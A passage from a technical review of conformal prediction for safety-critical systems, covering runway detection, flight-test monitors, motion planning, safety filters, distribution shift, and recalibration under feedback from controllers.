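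The experiment also showed that detectors can score well on a standard test even when their predicted boxes cut off part of the runway. Before calibration, the two detectors scored 97% and 98% on a standard measure that requires only enough overlap between the predicted box and the runway, but about 1% on a stricter version that also requires the box to contain the whole runway. Calibration raised the stricter score to between 53% and 57% and lowered the standard score by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

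Even so, about a quarter of the calibrated boxes cut off part of the runway, which is far too many for a landing system that relies on the camera alone. The guarantee applies to one detected runway in one image. Combining successive images would help less than if their errors were independent, because a problem such as haze or low sun in one image is likely to affect the next. Average coverage over real and synthetic images could also hide lower coverage on the real ones, which is what matters in flight.

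### Flight tests

Test pilots fly manoeuvres to learn how a new aircraft behaves, so nobody knows beforehand exactly how it will respond. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed to alert the pilot to break off a manoeuvre at least 0.25 seconds before the aircraft becomes unsafe.

The simulations used a simplified mathematical model of an aircraft, supplied by members of the US Air Force test pilot school. In each simulated flight, the pilot commands the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The computer draws the aircraft's characteristics at random from a known range. A flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity.

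The monitor works as follows.

1. Simulate flights until 50 of them have become unsafe, and keep the safe ones too.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from its last three measurements.
3. Score each predicted state by its squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus its squared distance to the nearest safe one. A low score means danger.
4. Compute this score for each of the 50 unsafe flights, 0.25 seconds before the failure, comparing it with the other 49.
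5. Choose the alert threshold from the sorted scores, so that an unsafe flight goes without a timely alert with probability at most α.

The guarantee covers only unsafe flights. If it covered all flights and unsafe ones were rare, a monitor that never gave an alert could meet it. With 50 unsafe flights, the smallest usable α is 1/51, or about 2%. The calculation doesn't limit false alarms, so Feldman and colleagues measured those separately.

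They built the monitor from ten different sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested it on 500 simulated flights. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen level at every setting. The monitor also gave fewer false alarms than most alternatives, including one that looked only at the current acceleration, but it did not beat a simpler rule that predicts the acceleration and alerts when the prediction is too high. The nearest-neighbour score may be unnecessary where engineers can write down the safety limit, as they can here. It would have an advantage where only an expert or a slow structural analysis can judge whether a flight was safe.

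The exchangeable unit is a whole simulated flight, which matches the pilot's concern better than a single measurement would. But the guarantee carries over to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's characteristics resemble a random draw from the simulated range, and engineers run flight tests because they are unsure of those characteristics. A warning of 0.25 seconds is barely longer than a person takes to react to a simple signal, so a pilot would probably need more time.

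### Air traffic control

A forecast of controllers' workload could help supervisors split a busy sector of airspace in time. For *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked retired controllers to handle simulated approaches to Phoenix and rate their own workload from 1 to 7. The three 25-minute scenarios had normal traffic, heavy traffic, and heavy traffic with disruptions such as a runway change or a communication error.

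A neural network predicts the next rating from recent snapshots of the traffic, and conformal prediction turns that rating into a set. A supervisor might see "5 or 6" instead of "5". A set of several ratings will contain the right one more often than a single prediction will match it, even if the network's predictions are no better, but Pang and colleagues describe this as a gain in accuracy.

Each case is a short window of traffic with one rating. Ratings from the same controller in the same session depend on each other, since a controller who is tired at minute 20 is likely to be tired at minute 21. A guarantee for a new controller would need many controllers in the calibration set, with each controller counted as one case.

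Zouzou and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Ernez and colleagues that applied conformal prediction to speech recognition for air traffic control. Neither application involves choosing a route or keeping aircraft apart.

### Road users in fog and darkness

Object detection with cameras on cars, as on trains, involves a trade-off between missed objects and false alarms. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured both in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. They applied the threshold step of the 2025 method by Andéol and colleagues to recorded road images. Their loss is stricter than a count of boxes because an object counts as found only if a box matches its position and class. They allowed the detector to miss an average of 20% of the objects in an image.

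They compared a shared threshold with separate ones for each kind of weather or light.

| Conditions | Objects missed with a shared threshold | Objects missed with separate thresholds | False alarms per image with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, snow and sand | 25.1% in fog | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| Night, where the shared threshold came from clear days | 28% to 36% | Within the 20% limit | 43 to 117 |

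In fog, the shared threshold exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Each separate threshold applies to one kind of weather, with the image as the unit. To use these thresholds, the system must know which kind of weather it is in, but the researchers' own camera-based estimators could not reliably tell fog from other conditions.

The last column shows why a guarantee on misses alone is a poor specification. A car can't brake for 117 false detections in one image, so a later stage, which the guarantee doesn't cover, has to discard most of them and may discard real objects too. A 20% limit on misses is also very lenient for pedestrians.

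Taylor and colleagues propose letting the user directly set λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of showing a real object, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is λp for dropping it and 1 − p for keeping it. The system therefore keeps the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, it keeps every box with a probability of 10% or more. The rule needs accurate probabilities, which a separate model estimates from the detector's outputs, and it gives no guarantee about misses. The researchers plan to restore a guarantee by choosing λ with conformal risk control.

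When they repeated the 2025 experiments with the official software, they got smaller box corrections than the published ones, most likely because of how the software rescales boxes when it processes several images together. This illustrates Bellotti and Zhao's point that a guarantee depends on correct code.

### From prediction errors to a safety distance

A self-driving car also has to predict where the people it has detected will go. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that turns the errors of such predictions into a distance the car must keep from those people. The method works with any model that predicts movement.

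1. Record how people move through a scene, and set some of the recordings aside for calibration.
2. For each future step, measure the distance between the predicted and the true position. If there are several people, take the largest error.
3. Choose a risk level α for a journey of T steps, and compute a conformal radius for each step with a risk level of α/T.
4. Plan a route that keeps the minimum safe distance plus the radius from every predicted position.

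The probability that at least one of the T radii is too small is at most T × α/T = α. Suppose the car must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian, and the radius is 0.4 metres for one second ahead and 1.5 metres for three seconds ahead. The plan then keeps the car at least 0.9 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position at one second and at least 2 metres from it at three seconds. If the pedestrian is within 1.5 metres of the position predicted for three seconds ahead, the car will be at least 0.5 metres away from them.

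Dividing α among the steps means the method needs more data. With 20 steps and α = 0.05, each step has a risk level of 0.0025 and needs at least 399 recordings. Binny and Dixit's score, the largest error over the whole trajectory, needs only 19. Used on its own, it gives every step the same radius, which is too wide for the near future. An engineer can avoid this by dividing each error by its typical size at that step, much as Balaraman and colleagues did for their joint margins on transmission lines. For a risk of one in a million per journey, dividing α requires about 20 million recordings, and using the largest error requires about 1 million.

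Predictions get worse with time, so a plan made once at the start would have to leave a wide margin. The car instead uses model predictive control, planning again at every step. For this setup, Lindemann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the errors of all the one-step predictions made during the journey stay within their radii.

The method treats full recordings of scenes, with everyone in them, as exchangeable, so it doesn't need to assume that a pedestrian's successive positions are independent. It does assume that the car's movements don't change how other people behave. The planner must also find a route that satisfies the constraints. In a dense crowd the circles may leave no gap, and the car must then stand still or take a route that the guarantee doesn't cover. Lindemann and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation, including a car at an intersection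 full of pedestrians.

Recent planners keep this structure but change how they choose the radius or the predictor. Eom and Ersal's planner sets the radius from a limit on tail risk. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2025) addresses how long predictions take when there are many moving obstacles. Its planner estimates the collision risk of each obstacle, then uses a slow, accurate model for the dangerous ones and a fast, rough model for the others. Each model has its own conformal radii. In the paper's simulations, this planner gave the best balance between avoiding collisions and reaching the goal quickly.

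The planner leaves out obstacles whose estimated risk is negligible, and the guarantee does not cover them, just as the box-by-box guarantee on railways does not cover missed signals. The risk estimate assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so the planner could leave out an obstacle that moves erratically. The radii come from all the calibration trajectories, but the accurate model handles only the obstacles that look dangerous. If those are harder to predict than average, coverage among them may also be below the target. Calibrating each model on the kind of obstacle it will handle would be safer.

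### Safety filters for learned controllers

In these planners, an optimizer chooses the route, and only the predictions are learned. Reinforcement learning instead trains a controller by trial and error to choose the actions itself. Such a controller reacts quickly, but its training doesn't guarantee that it will avoid a collision. In *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) leave the trained controller unchanged and place a second neural network, the filter, between it and the vehicle.

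At every step, the software predicts where the other people or vehicles will go and simulates the route the controller would take in response over the next few steps. The filter receives this intended route, the predictions and their conformal radii, and outputs a new series of actions. These should keep the vehicle as close as possible to the intended route while staying at least the minimum distance plus the radius from everyone else. The vehicle carries out the first action, and the process repeats.

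The radii depend only on how well the software predicts other people, so an engineer can replace the controller without collecting new calibration data, as long as those people keep behaving in the same way. Each calibration unit is again a whole recorded trajectory of everyone in the scene. Like the planner of Lindemann and colleagues, the filter assumes that other people do not react to the vehicle.

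In simulations by Strawn and colleagues, adding the filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning reduced collisions by 80%. Adding it to a more cautious conventional controller, which often ran out of time before reaching its goal, reduced these timeouts by 67%. Routes with the filter were 18% shorter than those with a safety method that assumes errors follow a bell curve. These figures come from three different comparisons, so no single controller achieved all of them.

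The formal guarantee is weaker than the method's design suggests, because it assumes that the new route stays outside the radii. An optimizer would enforce this as a hard constraint, but the filter is a neural network whose training merely penalizes routes that come too close. It may output an action that breaks the constraint, most likely in situations unlike those in its training data. The software could check the distances before each action in almost no time, but the vehicle would still need a safe fallback whenever the check failed.

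## When can past cases stand in for future ones?

Suppose a grid operator calibrates a margin for line flow on a year in which storms or high demand put the grid under stress in 20% of hours. The margin misses the true flow in 5% of normal hours and 30% of stressed ones. The overall miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, which meets the operator's 10% target. The next year is stormier, and half of the hours are stressed. The miss rate rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%, although the forecasts are as good as before in both kinds of hour.

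This is a distribution shift. The calibration hours and the new hour are no longer exchangeable, so the conformal guarantee no longer applies. The weather caused this shift, but a controller can also cause one by its own actions, which is a harder problem. Statisticians have several remedies for shifts from outside, but all of them require some knowledge of future conditions, which operators often lack.

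### How networks break exchangeability

Consecutive measurements resemble each other. In a real-time market, for example, each dispatch problem is nearly a copy of the last, but Li and colleagues assume for their cost intervals that the problems are independent draws from one distribution.

Conditions also change over longer periods, and demand varies with the seasons. European railways introduce a new timetable every December, which changes which trains meet at each junction. When a grid company opens a new line or switches one off for maintenance, the current divides differently among the others, so the same weather and demand produce different flows. Severe storms are a problem because they are so rare that a calibration set may contain only a handful.

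In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on predictions of electricity transfers between New South Wales and Victoria in Australia, using data from two and a half years between 1996 and 1999. To remove the daily cycle, they kept only the hours from 9 a.m. to noon, which left 3,444 measurements. After the first 100, they predicted each transfer from prices and demand, using all earlier data to fit and calibrate the model. They then shuffled the data and repeated the experiment. The target coverage was 90%, and interval widths are given as fractions of the full range of transfers.

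| Method | Coverage, true order | Average width, true order | Coverage, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| More weight on recent errors | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| More weight on recent data in the model too | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

Ordinary conformal prediction fell short mainly in the middle of the period, when transfers were more erratic than before.

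The last column shows how an engineer can misjudge future coverage. If she shuffles a year's records before dividing them into calibration and test cases, the two sets are exchangeable by construction, so her test will show about 90% coverage whatever happens next year. Testing on a later period, as Balaraman and colleagues did with their line margins, is a more realistic check.

Correlated cases can still be exchangeable. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable. Suppose all the trains in a new fleet have the same unknown brake defect. Their braking distances are correlated, but a margin calibrated on some of the trains still works for another train from that fleet, which has the same defect, though it may not work for the next fleet.

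### What correlation does to the sample size

Suppose a margin misses 10% of hours, and the misses come in runs. The chance of a miss is 82% in the hour after a miss and 2% in the hour after no miss. The correlation between misses in neighbouring hours is then 0.8.

The effective sample size is the number of independent hours that would give an equally precise estimate of the miss rate. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is ρ and it fades by the same factor with each further hour, the standard formula for a long series of n hours is

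n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

With ρ = 0.8, a year of 8,760 hours is equivalent to about 973 independent hours. The standard deviation of the miss rate across calibration sets rises from about 0.3 to 1 percentage point.

Correlation does less harm to the average miss rate if the series is stationary, so that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A long calibration set then contains the usual mix of calm and stormy hours, and their order doesn't affect the threshold. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves that coverage holds approximately for stationary β-mixing series, in which events become nearly independent as the time between them grows. The approximation improves as the dependence weakens. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) improves on earlier bounds on the lost coverage by using a "switch coefficient", which measures how far the scores are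 from exchangeable.

An operator can estimate the correlation between neighbouring hours from her records, but not easily how fast all dependence fades, because that depends on every possible pattern of past and future events. Stationarity is an even stronger assumption, because a new line or timetable violates it. Even if coverage is right on average, the operator in the example has an 82% chance of a second miss in the hour after the first.

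### Choosing what counts as a case

Cases that cover longer periods are closer to exchangeable, but there are fewer of them. The table shows this tradeoff for an operator with ten years of records and losses between 0 and 1.

| One case | Cases in ten years | Smallest usable α | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 87,600 | 0.001% | Neighbouring hours have similar weather |
| Day | 3,650 | 0.03% | Weather systems last for days |
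| Week | 520 | 0.2% | Seasons |
| Year | 10 | 9% | New lines, new power plants, changing demand |

Treating each day as one case is often a reasonable compromise. The engineer can define the loss as the share of the day's hours in which the flow exceeds the upper limit. This loss never rises as the margin grows, so conformal risk control limits the expected share for the next day. The hours within a day may depend on each other in any way, as long as the days are exchangeable.

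For almost any network, the minute is a poor unit for counting past cases. A minute-by-minute record of one storm contains hundreds of measurements but gives little information about how the next storm will differ.

Past cases can also be a poor guide when they come from different places. Barber and colleagues used data from 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote in 1,957 other counties. Ordinary conformal prediction gave ranges that contained the actual change in only 74.3% of those counties. A railway that calibrates on some routes and runs trains on others takes a similar risk, unless it counts each route as one case.

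### Weighting past cases when the shift is known

If the operator had known that half of next year's hours would be stressed, she could have corrected her margin in advance. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the outcome for a given input has the same distribution as before. Each calibration case receives the weight

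w(x) = (density of x in use) / (density of x in calibration).

This is the likelihood ratio. For a new input x, the threshold q is the smallest value that satisfies

(total weight of calibration cases with scores above q + w(x)) / (total weight of all calibration cases + w(x)) ≤ α.

With equal weights, this is ordinary conformal prediction. The proof again treats the n + 1 cases as known, but not which one is new. Under covariate shift, each case's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight.

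Suppose the operator has 1,000 independent calibration hours, 800 normal and 200 stressed. The share of stressed hours rises from 20% to 50%, so each stressed hour gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each normal hour gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weights add up to 1,000. Her old margin missed 40 normal and 60 stressed hours, which together weigh 25 + 150 = 175 and so reproduce the miss rate of 17.5%. For a new stressed hour, the missed weight can be at most 0.1 × 1,002.5 − 2.5, or about 98, so she has to widen the margin.

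Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the method to conformal risk control. The chosen setting is the smallest λ for which

(Σ w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ(λ) + w(x)B) / (Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α.

The formula includes the weight of the new case, so the software has to solve it again for every case. Eom and Ersal, who use the same formula to control tail risk, avoid this by substituting the largest possible weight. The result is slightly more cautious, but they can calculate it before the vehicle starts driving.

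Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They drew test cases so that some inputs were more common than in calibration. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases instead of the intended 90%. Weighting each calibration case by the true ratio of its input's frequency in testing to its frequency in calibration raised coverage to 90.8%.

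#### The price of unequal weights

Coverage also varied more from split to split, because a few cases with large weights dominate the calculation. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each case's weight. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only that many cases, coverage varied by almost the same amount.

In the example, the 1,000 hours have an effective sample size of 640. If only five of them had been stressed, each of the five would have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would fall to about 20. The margin for a new stressed hour would then have to cover all five. If the calibration set had no stressed hours, there would be none to weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that the method requires any input possible in use to be possible in calibration too.

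#### Can an operator know the ratio?

She can estimate the ratio without waiting for outcomes. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, that input's weight is p/(1 − p). In their experiment, these weights worked as well as the true ratio, with coverage of 91.0%. One of their two classifiers sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 0.99. The guarantee assumes the true ratio, so it does not cover errors in the estimate.

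That experiment had only five input variables. A grid has thousands, but the problem is simpler if only one factor has changed. If storms have become more common but are otherwise unchanged, the operator needs only the old and new shares of stormy hours. She must still forecast the new share, since last month's weather may be a poor predictor of next winter's.

The method fails when a line is out of service, because the same weather and demand then produce a different flow. Adding the grid's layout to the inputs helps only if the calibration set contains that layout.

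Often the operator doesn't need the ratio. If she sets separate thresholds for normal and stressed hours, each with a miss rate of 10%, the overall rate is 10% for any mix of the two. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) generalizes this idea with a method that guarantees coverage under every covariate shift in a class the user chooses. For the two kinds of hour, separate thresholds seem the better choice, provided the operator has enough stressed hours to calibrate on and can recognize one when it comes.

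### Limiting the damage when the shift is unknown

Barber and colleagues do not require anyone to know the shift. The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each past case before seeing the data, usually with more weight on recent cases. The new case has a weight of 1. Let Z be the whole series, including the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same series with case i and the new case swapped. Coverage is then at least

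1 − α − Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds for any fixed weights. With likelihood-ratio weighting, by contrast, wrong weights can reduce coverage even when no shift has occurred.

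Suppose the cases are independent hours and the weights shrink by 1% for each hour into the past. If the distance between the distributions of an old hour and the new one grows by at most ε per hour of age, coverage falls by at most 2ε/(1 − 0.99), or 200ε. A drift of 0.0001 per hour therefore reduces coverage by at most two percentage points.

Sudden changes are worse because there is no guarantee immediately afterwards. If conditions then stay stable for k hours, the bound on the loss is 0.99ᵏ. After a week the bound still allows a loss of 18 points, and it takes about 19 days to fall below one point. A line that is out for a week of maintenance would be back in service long before then. Faster-shrinking weights would shorten the wait but leave less data. If they shrink by 10% per hour, they add up to only 9, so α cannot be below 0.1.

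An operator usually can't calculate these distances because they depend on the distribution of the next case, and she will see only one draw from it, after the decision. Barber and colleagues reply that she needs only a qualitative idea of the shift to choose sensible weights, for example that recent hours are more relevant than old ones. The Australian data support this. But a qualitative idea doesn't give her a number to show a regulator, and Barber and colleagues call it an "important open question" whether one can tell from the data if coverage will hold.

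The actual loss of coverage may be much smaller than this bound. Barber and colleagues prove a stronger version that uses only the distances between the series of scores. If winter raises demand but leaves the forecast errors unchanged, coverage does not fall. A forecaster that already accounts for the season therefore prevents some of the loss.

The bound is least useful at strict risk levels because the loss is added to α. With α = 0.1%, a loss of one percentage point raises the permitted miss rate to 1.1%, which is 11 times as high.

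#### The same bound for losses

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extended this result to monotone losses between A and B. They choose the smallest λ for which

(Σ wᵢLᵢ(λ) + B) / (Σ wᵢ + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is at most α plus (B − A) times the weighted average distance from the coverage bound.

In simulations with a target average loss of 20%, ordinary conformal risk control had an average loss of 24.6% when conditions changed suddenly and 22.5% when they drifted. With weights that shrank by 1% per step, the losses were 19.6% and 18.2%. For the Australian data, the loss was the distance between the true transfer and the nearest end of the interval. The weighted method's loss stayed close to its target through the erratic period, while the ordinary method's loss exceeded it.

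The factor B − A is a serious problem for blackouts. In the earlier example, where a grid could fall short by 100,000 megawatt-hours and the target average loss was 0.1 megawatt-hours, a weighted average distance of only 0.001 can raise the permitted average loss by as much as 100 megawatt-hours.

Farinhas and colleagues also propose a formula for choosing the weights, which balances keeping the loss of coverage small against using enough data. It again requires the distances. For steady drift, it gives weights that shrink by a constant factor, like those of Barber and colleagues, but the user still has to guess the factor.

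### A margin for every shift within a distance

Robust conformal prediction takes a maximum distance r as given and makes the margin large enough for every distribution within r of the calibration distribution. The margin needed depends on how the engineer measures distance.

If cases are independent, a shift of total variation distance r can raise the miss rate by at most r, so she calibrates at α − r instead of α. This can be far too cautious. When stressed hours go from 20% to 50%, the distance can be as large as 0.3, and no finite margin gives a guarantee at α = 0.1, yet the miss rate actually rose by 7.5 points. The bound has to cover the worst case, where the margin misses all of the extra stressed hours and none of the normal hours they replace.

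If she can instead assume that a shift changes each prediction error by at most r metres, she only needs to add r to the margin. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance combines both ideas by allowing every error to change slightly and a small share to change by any amount.

#### Planning with generated calibration data

A large r makes a vehicle too cautious to move through traffic. In *When Environments Shift* (2026), Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues keep r small with a five-step method that generates calibration data for the current conditions.

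1. Record how other road users move under various conditions, and describe each condition by something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density.
2. Train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate the prediction errors typical of each condition.
3. While driving, observe the current condition and generate errors for it.
4. Calculate the conformal threshold from these errors, and enlarge it to allow for a distance of r between generated and real errors.
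5. Plan a route that stays outside the resulting regions, and replan at every step.

The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles. Ten settings differed in where the obstacles were heading, and the observed condition was the obstacles' average sideways speed. The diffusion model's training data came from five of the settings and included none from the other five.

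Both robust versions, which estimated r in different ways, met the 90% coverage target in all ten settings and avoided nearly all collisions. A planner with fixed calibration data often violated the safety distance when it planned only once, at the start. Generated data without the extra allowance also led to violations. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate alone does not show that the prediction regions were valid.

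Each planning step took less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated samples. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second.

They acknowledge that nobody can know r without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from real trajectories recorded under the same condition, or under the most similar conditions if no such recordings exist. This approach is plausible for a traffic density between two already recorded, and four of the five new settings lay between training settings. It gives no basis for choosing r on the first snowy day if all the recordings come from dry roads. As with earlier planners, the safety guarantee also requires a feasible route at every step.

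### Detecting a shift from the data

An operator can also watch for signs that the cases are no longer exchangeable. Barber and colleagues cite Vovk's work on tests that use conformal scores, and work by Volkhonskiy and colleagues on using such tests to detect sudden changes. Vovk and colleagues had already found drift in the Australian electricity data.

The tests use the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. They also use the fact that, if the cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the newest score's rank is independent of the earlier ranks. An imaginary gambler, like the one used for confidence bounds, bets that the newest score will be among the largest 10%. Without a shift, the bets are fair, so the chance that the gambler's money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. The engineer raises an alarm if the money grows that much.

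Suppose the newest score counts as a miss if it is among the largest 10%, and each bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.75 after a miss and by 0.917 otherwise. The bet is fair at a miss rate of 10%, because 0.1 × 1.75 + 0.9 × 0.917 = 1. At a miss rate of 17.5%, the money tends to grow, but it takes about 176 cases to grow a hundredfold. The table gives approximate delays for three shifts, each with the best bet for the new miss rate.

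| Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Cases until the alarm | Misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 9 | 5 |
| 10% | 17.5% | 176 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 119,000 | 24 |

The test works well for a large change in a common error. It is far too slow when each miss is a dangerous failure, as in the last row, because it would mean waiting for 24 of them.

Real delays would be longer because the calculation assumes that the gambler knows the new miss rate and starts betting at the moment of the change. If 1,000 ordinary cases come first, the gambler loses almost everything on them, and the alarm for a rise to 17.5% takes about 1,030 cases instead of 176. New scores also join the pool used for later comparisons, so large errors gradually stop looking unusual.

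Engineers can avoid the early losses by topping up the gambler's money whenever it falls below the starting amount, but false alarms then become inevitable in the long run. If there is one case a day and false alarms must be at least ten years apart on average, the money must reach 3,650 times the starting amount before the alarm sounds. Detecting the rise to 17.5% then takes about 310 days.

Hourly cases accumulate faster than daily ones, but neighbouring hours are correlated. A run of misses in a single storm can therefore make the gambler rich even if the climate and the long-run miss rate have not changed. Daily cases reduce this problem, but collecting 176 of them takes almost six months.

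The operator can get an earlier warning by testing whether inputs such as wind and demand have changed, without waiting for outcomes. If the test raised an alarm, she would know that conditions had changed, but not whether the margin still covered enough hours. The test would raise no alarm if a line's behaviour had changed but the weather had not.

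## What happens when the controller changes its own data?

Splitting a substation means dividing its connections into two separate groups, which reroutes current through the surrounding lines. Suppose operators seldom do this, but a new learned controller does it every day to relieve overloads. The margin around the line-flow forecasts is based on years when the grid almost never had this layout, so nobody knows how large the forecast errors are in it. This is a feedback shift, a distribution shift caused by the controller's own actions.

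A feedback shift can start on the day a controller goes into service, and a more capable controller may cause a larger one because it departs further from past practice. Some controllers cause no feedback shift. For example, if balancing shares are fixed, as Balaraman and colleagues assume, deviations in line flow do not depend on the dispatch. Feedback is hard to avoid on a road because people react to the car.

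### Shifts that change only the inputs

In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) defined a relatively mild form called feedback covariate shift. They studied protein design but also gave self-driving systems that act on camera images as an example. The data arise in three steps.

1. The past cases are independent draws from one distribution.
2. Those cases determine a new distribution of inputs, for instance because an engineer trains a controller on them.
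3. A new input comes from this new distribution, but outcomes still depend on inputs in the same way, as in any covariate shift.

On a grid, the last condition is plausible if the inputs include the layout, because a split substation obeys the same physics whoever split it. On a road, the condition may hold if the recorded scene includes the car's next move, because a pedestrian may then respond to a given scene as before. If the predictor's input omits the car's plan, the condition fails because the same recorded input can now lead to different behaviour.

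The remedy is a version of likelihood-ratio weighting. The engineer tries each possible outcome y for the new case and adds the case to her data with that outcome. To weight each case, she calculates how likely her procedure would have been to choose that case's input after learning from all the other cases, then divides by how common the input was in the original data. She keeps y in the prediction set if the new case's score does not exceed the weighted threshold. With 1,000 past cases and 100 candidate outcomes, a direct implementation requires training about 100,000 models, which is impractical for a large neural network.

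She can avoid most of this work by keeping the calibration cases out of training. The controller then doesn't depend on them, and the ordinary weights for covariate shift are enough. But the controller depends on them again once she uses them to set a safety margin that constrains it.

### A margin that changes the errors it was meant to cover

A wider margin makes a car keep further from a pedestrian. The pedestrian may then walk differently, which changes the prediction errors and therefore the margin the car needs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this feedback loop makes a safe system unsafe on every run.

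In the example, a quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The controller applies a push u. According to the engineer's model, x changes at the rate u, so a positive push raises it. In reality x changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so a positive push lowers it.

The old controller always applies a push of −0.3, which raises x, so every run is safe. The engineer measures the model's largest error on each run of two time units and finds that it is at most 1.34 on 90% of runs. She then designs a new controller that stays as close as possible to the old push while keeping x safe, according to the model, for any error up to 1.34. The new controller applies a push of 1.34 − 0.5x, which is never below 0.84 at the start. But a positive push actually lowers x, so x falls below 0 on every run. The model's error is now at least 2.5 on every run, far above the 1.34 margin.

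The same design with a margin of zero would have kept x safe. The example is extreme, since almost any engineer would notice a model that has the direction of control backwards. But the calibration data did not show how large the errors would be under the new controller, and more data from the old controller would not have helped.

### Calibrating again after each deployment

The obvious response is to collect data under the new controller and recalibrate, as Binny and Dixit do for vehicles that react to each other.

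1. Drive with the current safety radii, starting from zero, and record a set of complete trajectories.
2. For each number of steps ahead, find the largest prediction error on each trajectory and compute a new conformal radius.
3. Move the current radius most of the way to the new one. This smoothing makes the behaviour of the other vehicles change more gradually.
4. Repeat until the radii hardly change.

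The process provably settles if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the distribution of trajectories changes when the radius changes, and the second is how much the calibrated radius changes when that distribution changes.

Suppose that a car driving with a radius of q metres causes traffic that needs a radius of 1 + 0.5q metres. The combined sensitivity is 0.5. Without smoothing, the radius starts at 0 and rises to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If the traffic needed 1 + 1.5q metres instead, the radius would rise to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, without limit. Even in the first case, every radius along the way is too small for the traffic it causes (at 1 metre, the car needs 1.5), so the safety guarantee applies only once the process has settled.

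The condition is hard to check in practice. Binny and Dixit argue that, under mild assumptions, the calibrated radius moves no further than the distribution does, but this holds only if the distribution has no large gaps near the threshold. Suppose 90% of trajectories have an error of 1 metre and 10% have an error of 5 metres, so the 90% radius is 1 metre. If one trajectory in a thousand changes from the small error to the large one, the average error rises by only 4 millimetres, but the radius jumps to 5 metres.

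#### Two and three vehicles

Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that start on a circle and cross to roughly the opposite side. Only one vehicle used conformal radii in the two-vehicle simulations, but all three did in the three-vehicle simulations. The one-time calibration used 1,000 trajectories, and the repeated method used 250 in each of four rounds. Another version also retrained the trajectory predictor in every round.

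| Vehicles and target miss rate | Method | Collisions | Predictions that missed | Goal reached safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 15% | No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Two, 15% | One calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two, 15% | Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two, 15% | Repeated, with retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three, 10% | No margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three, 10% | One calibration | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
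| Three, 10% | Repeated calibration | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, 10% | Repeated, with retraining | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The same calibration produced radii that were too wide with two vehicles and too narrow with three. The wide radii caused some runs to end in deadlock, and the narrow ones missed four times as often as intended. An engineer could not have predicted which error would occur.

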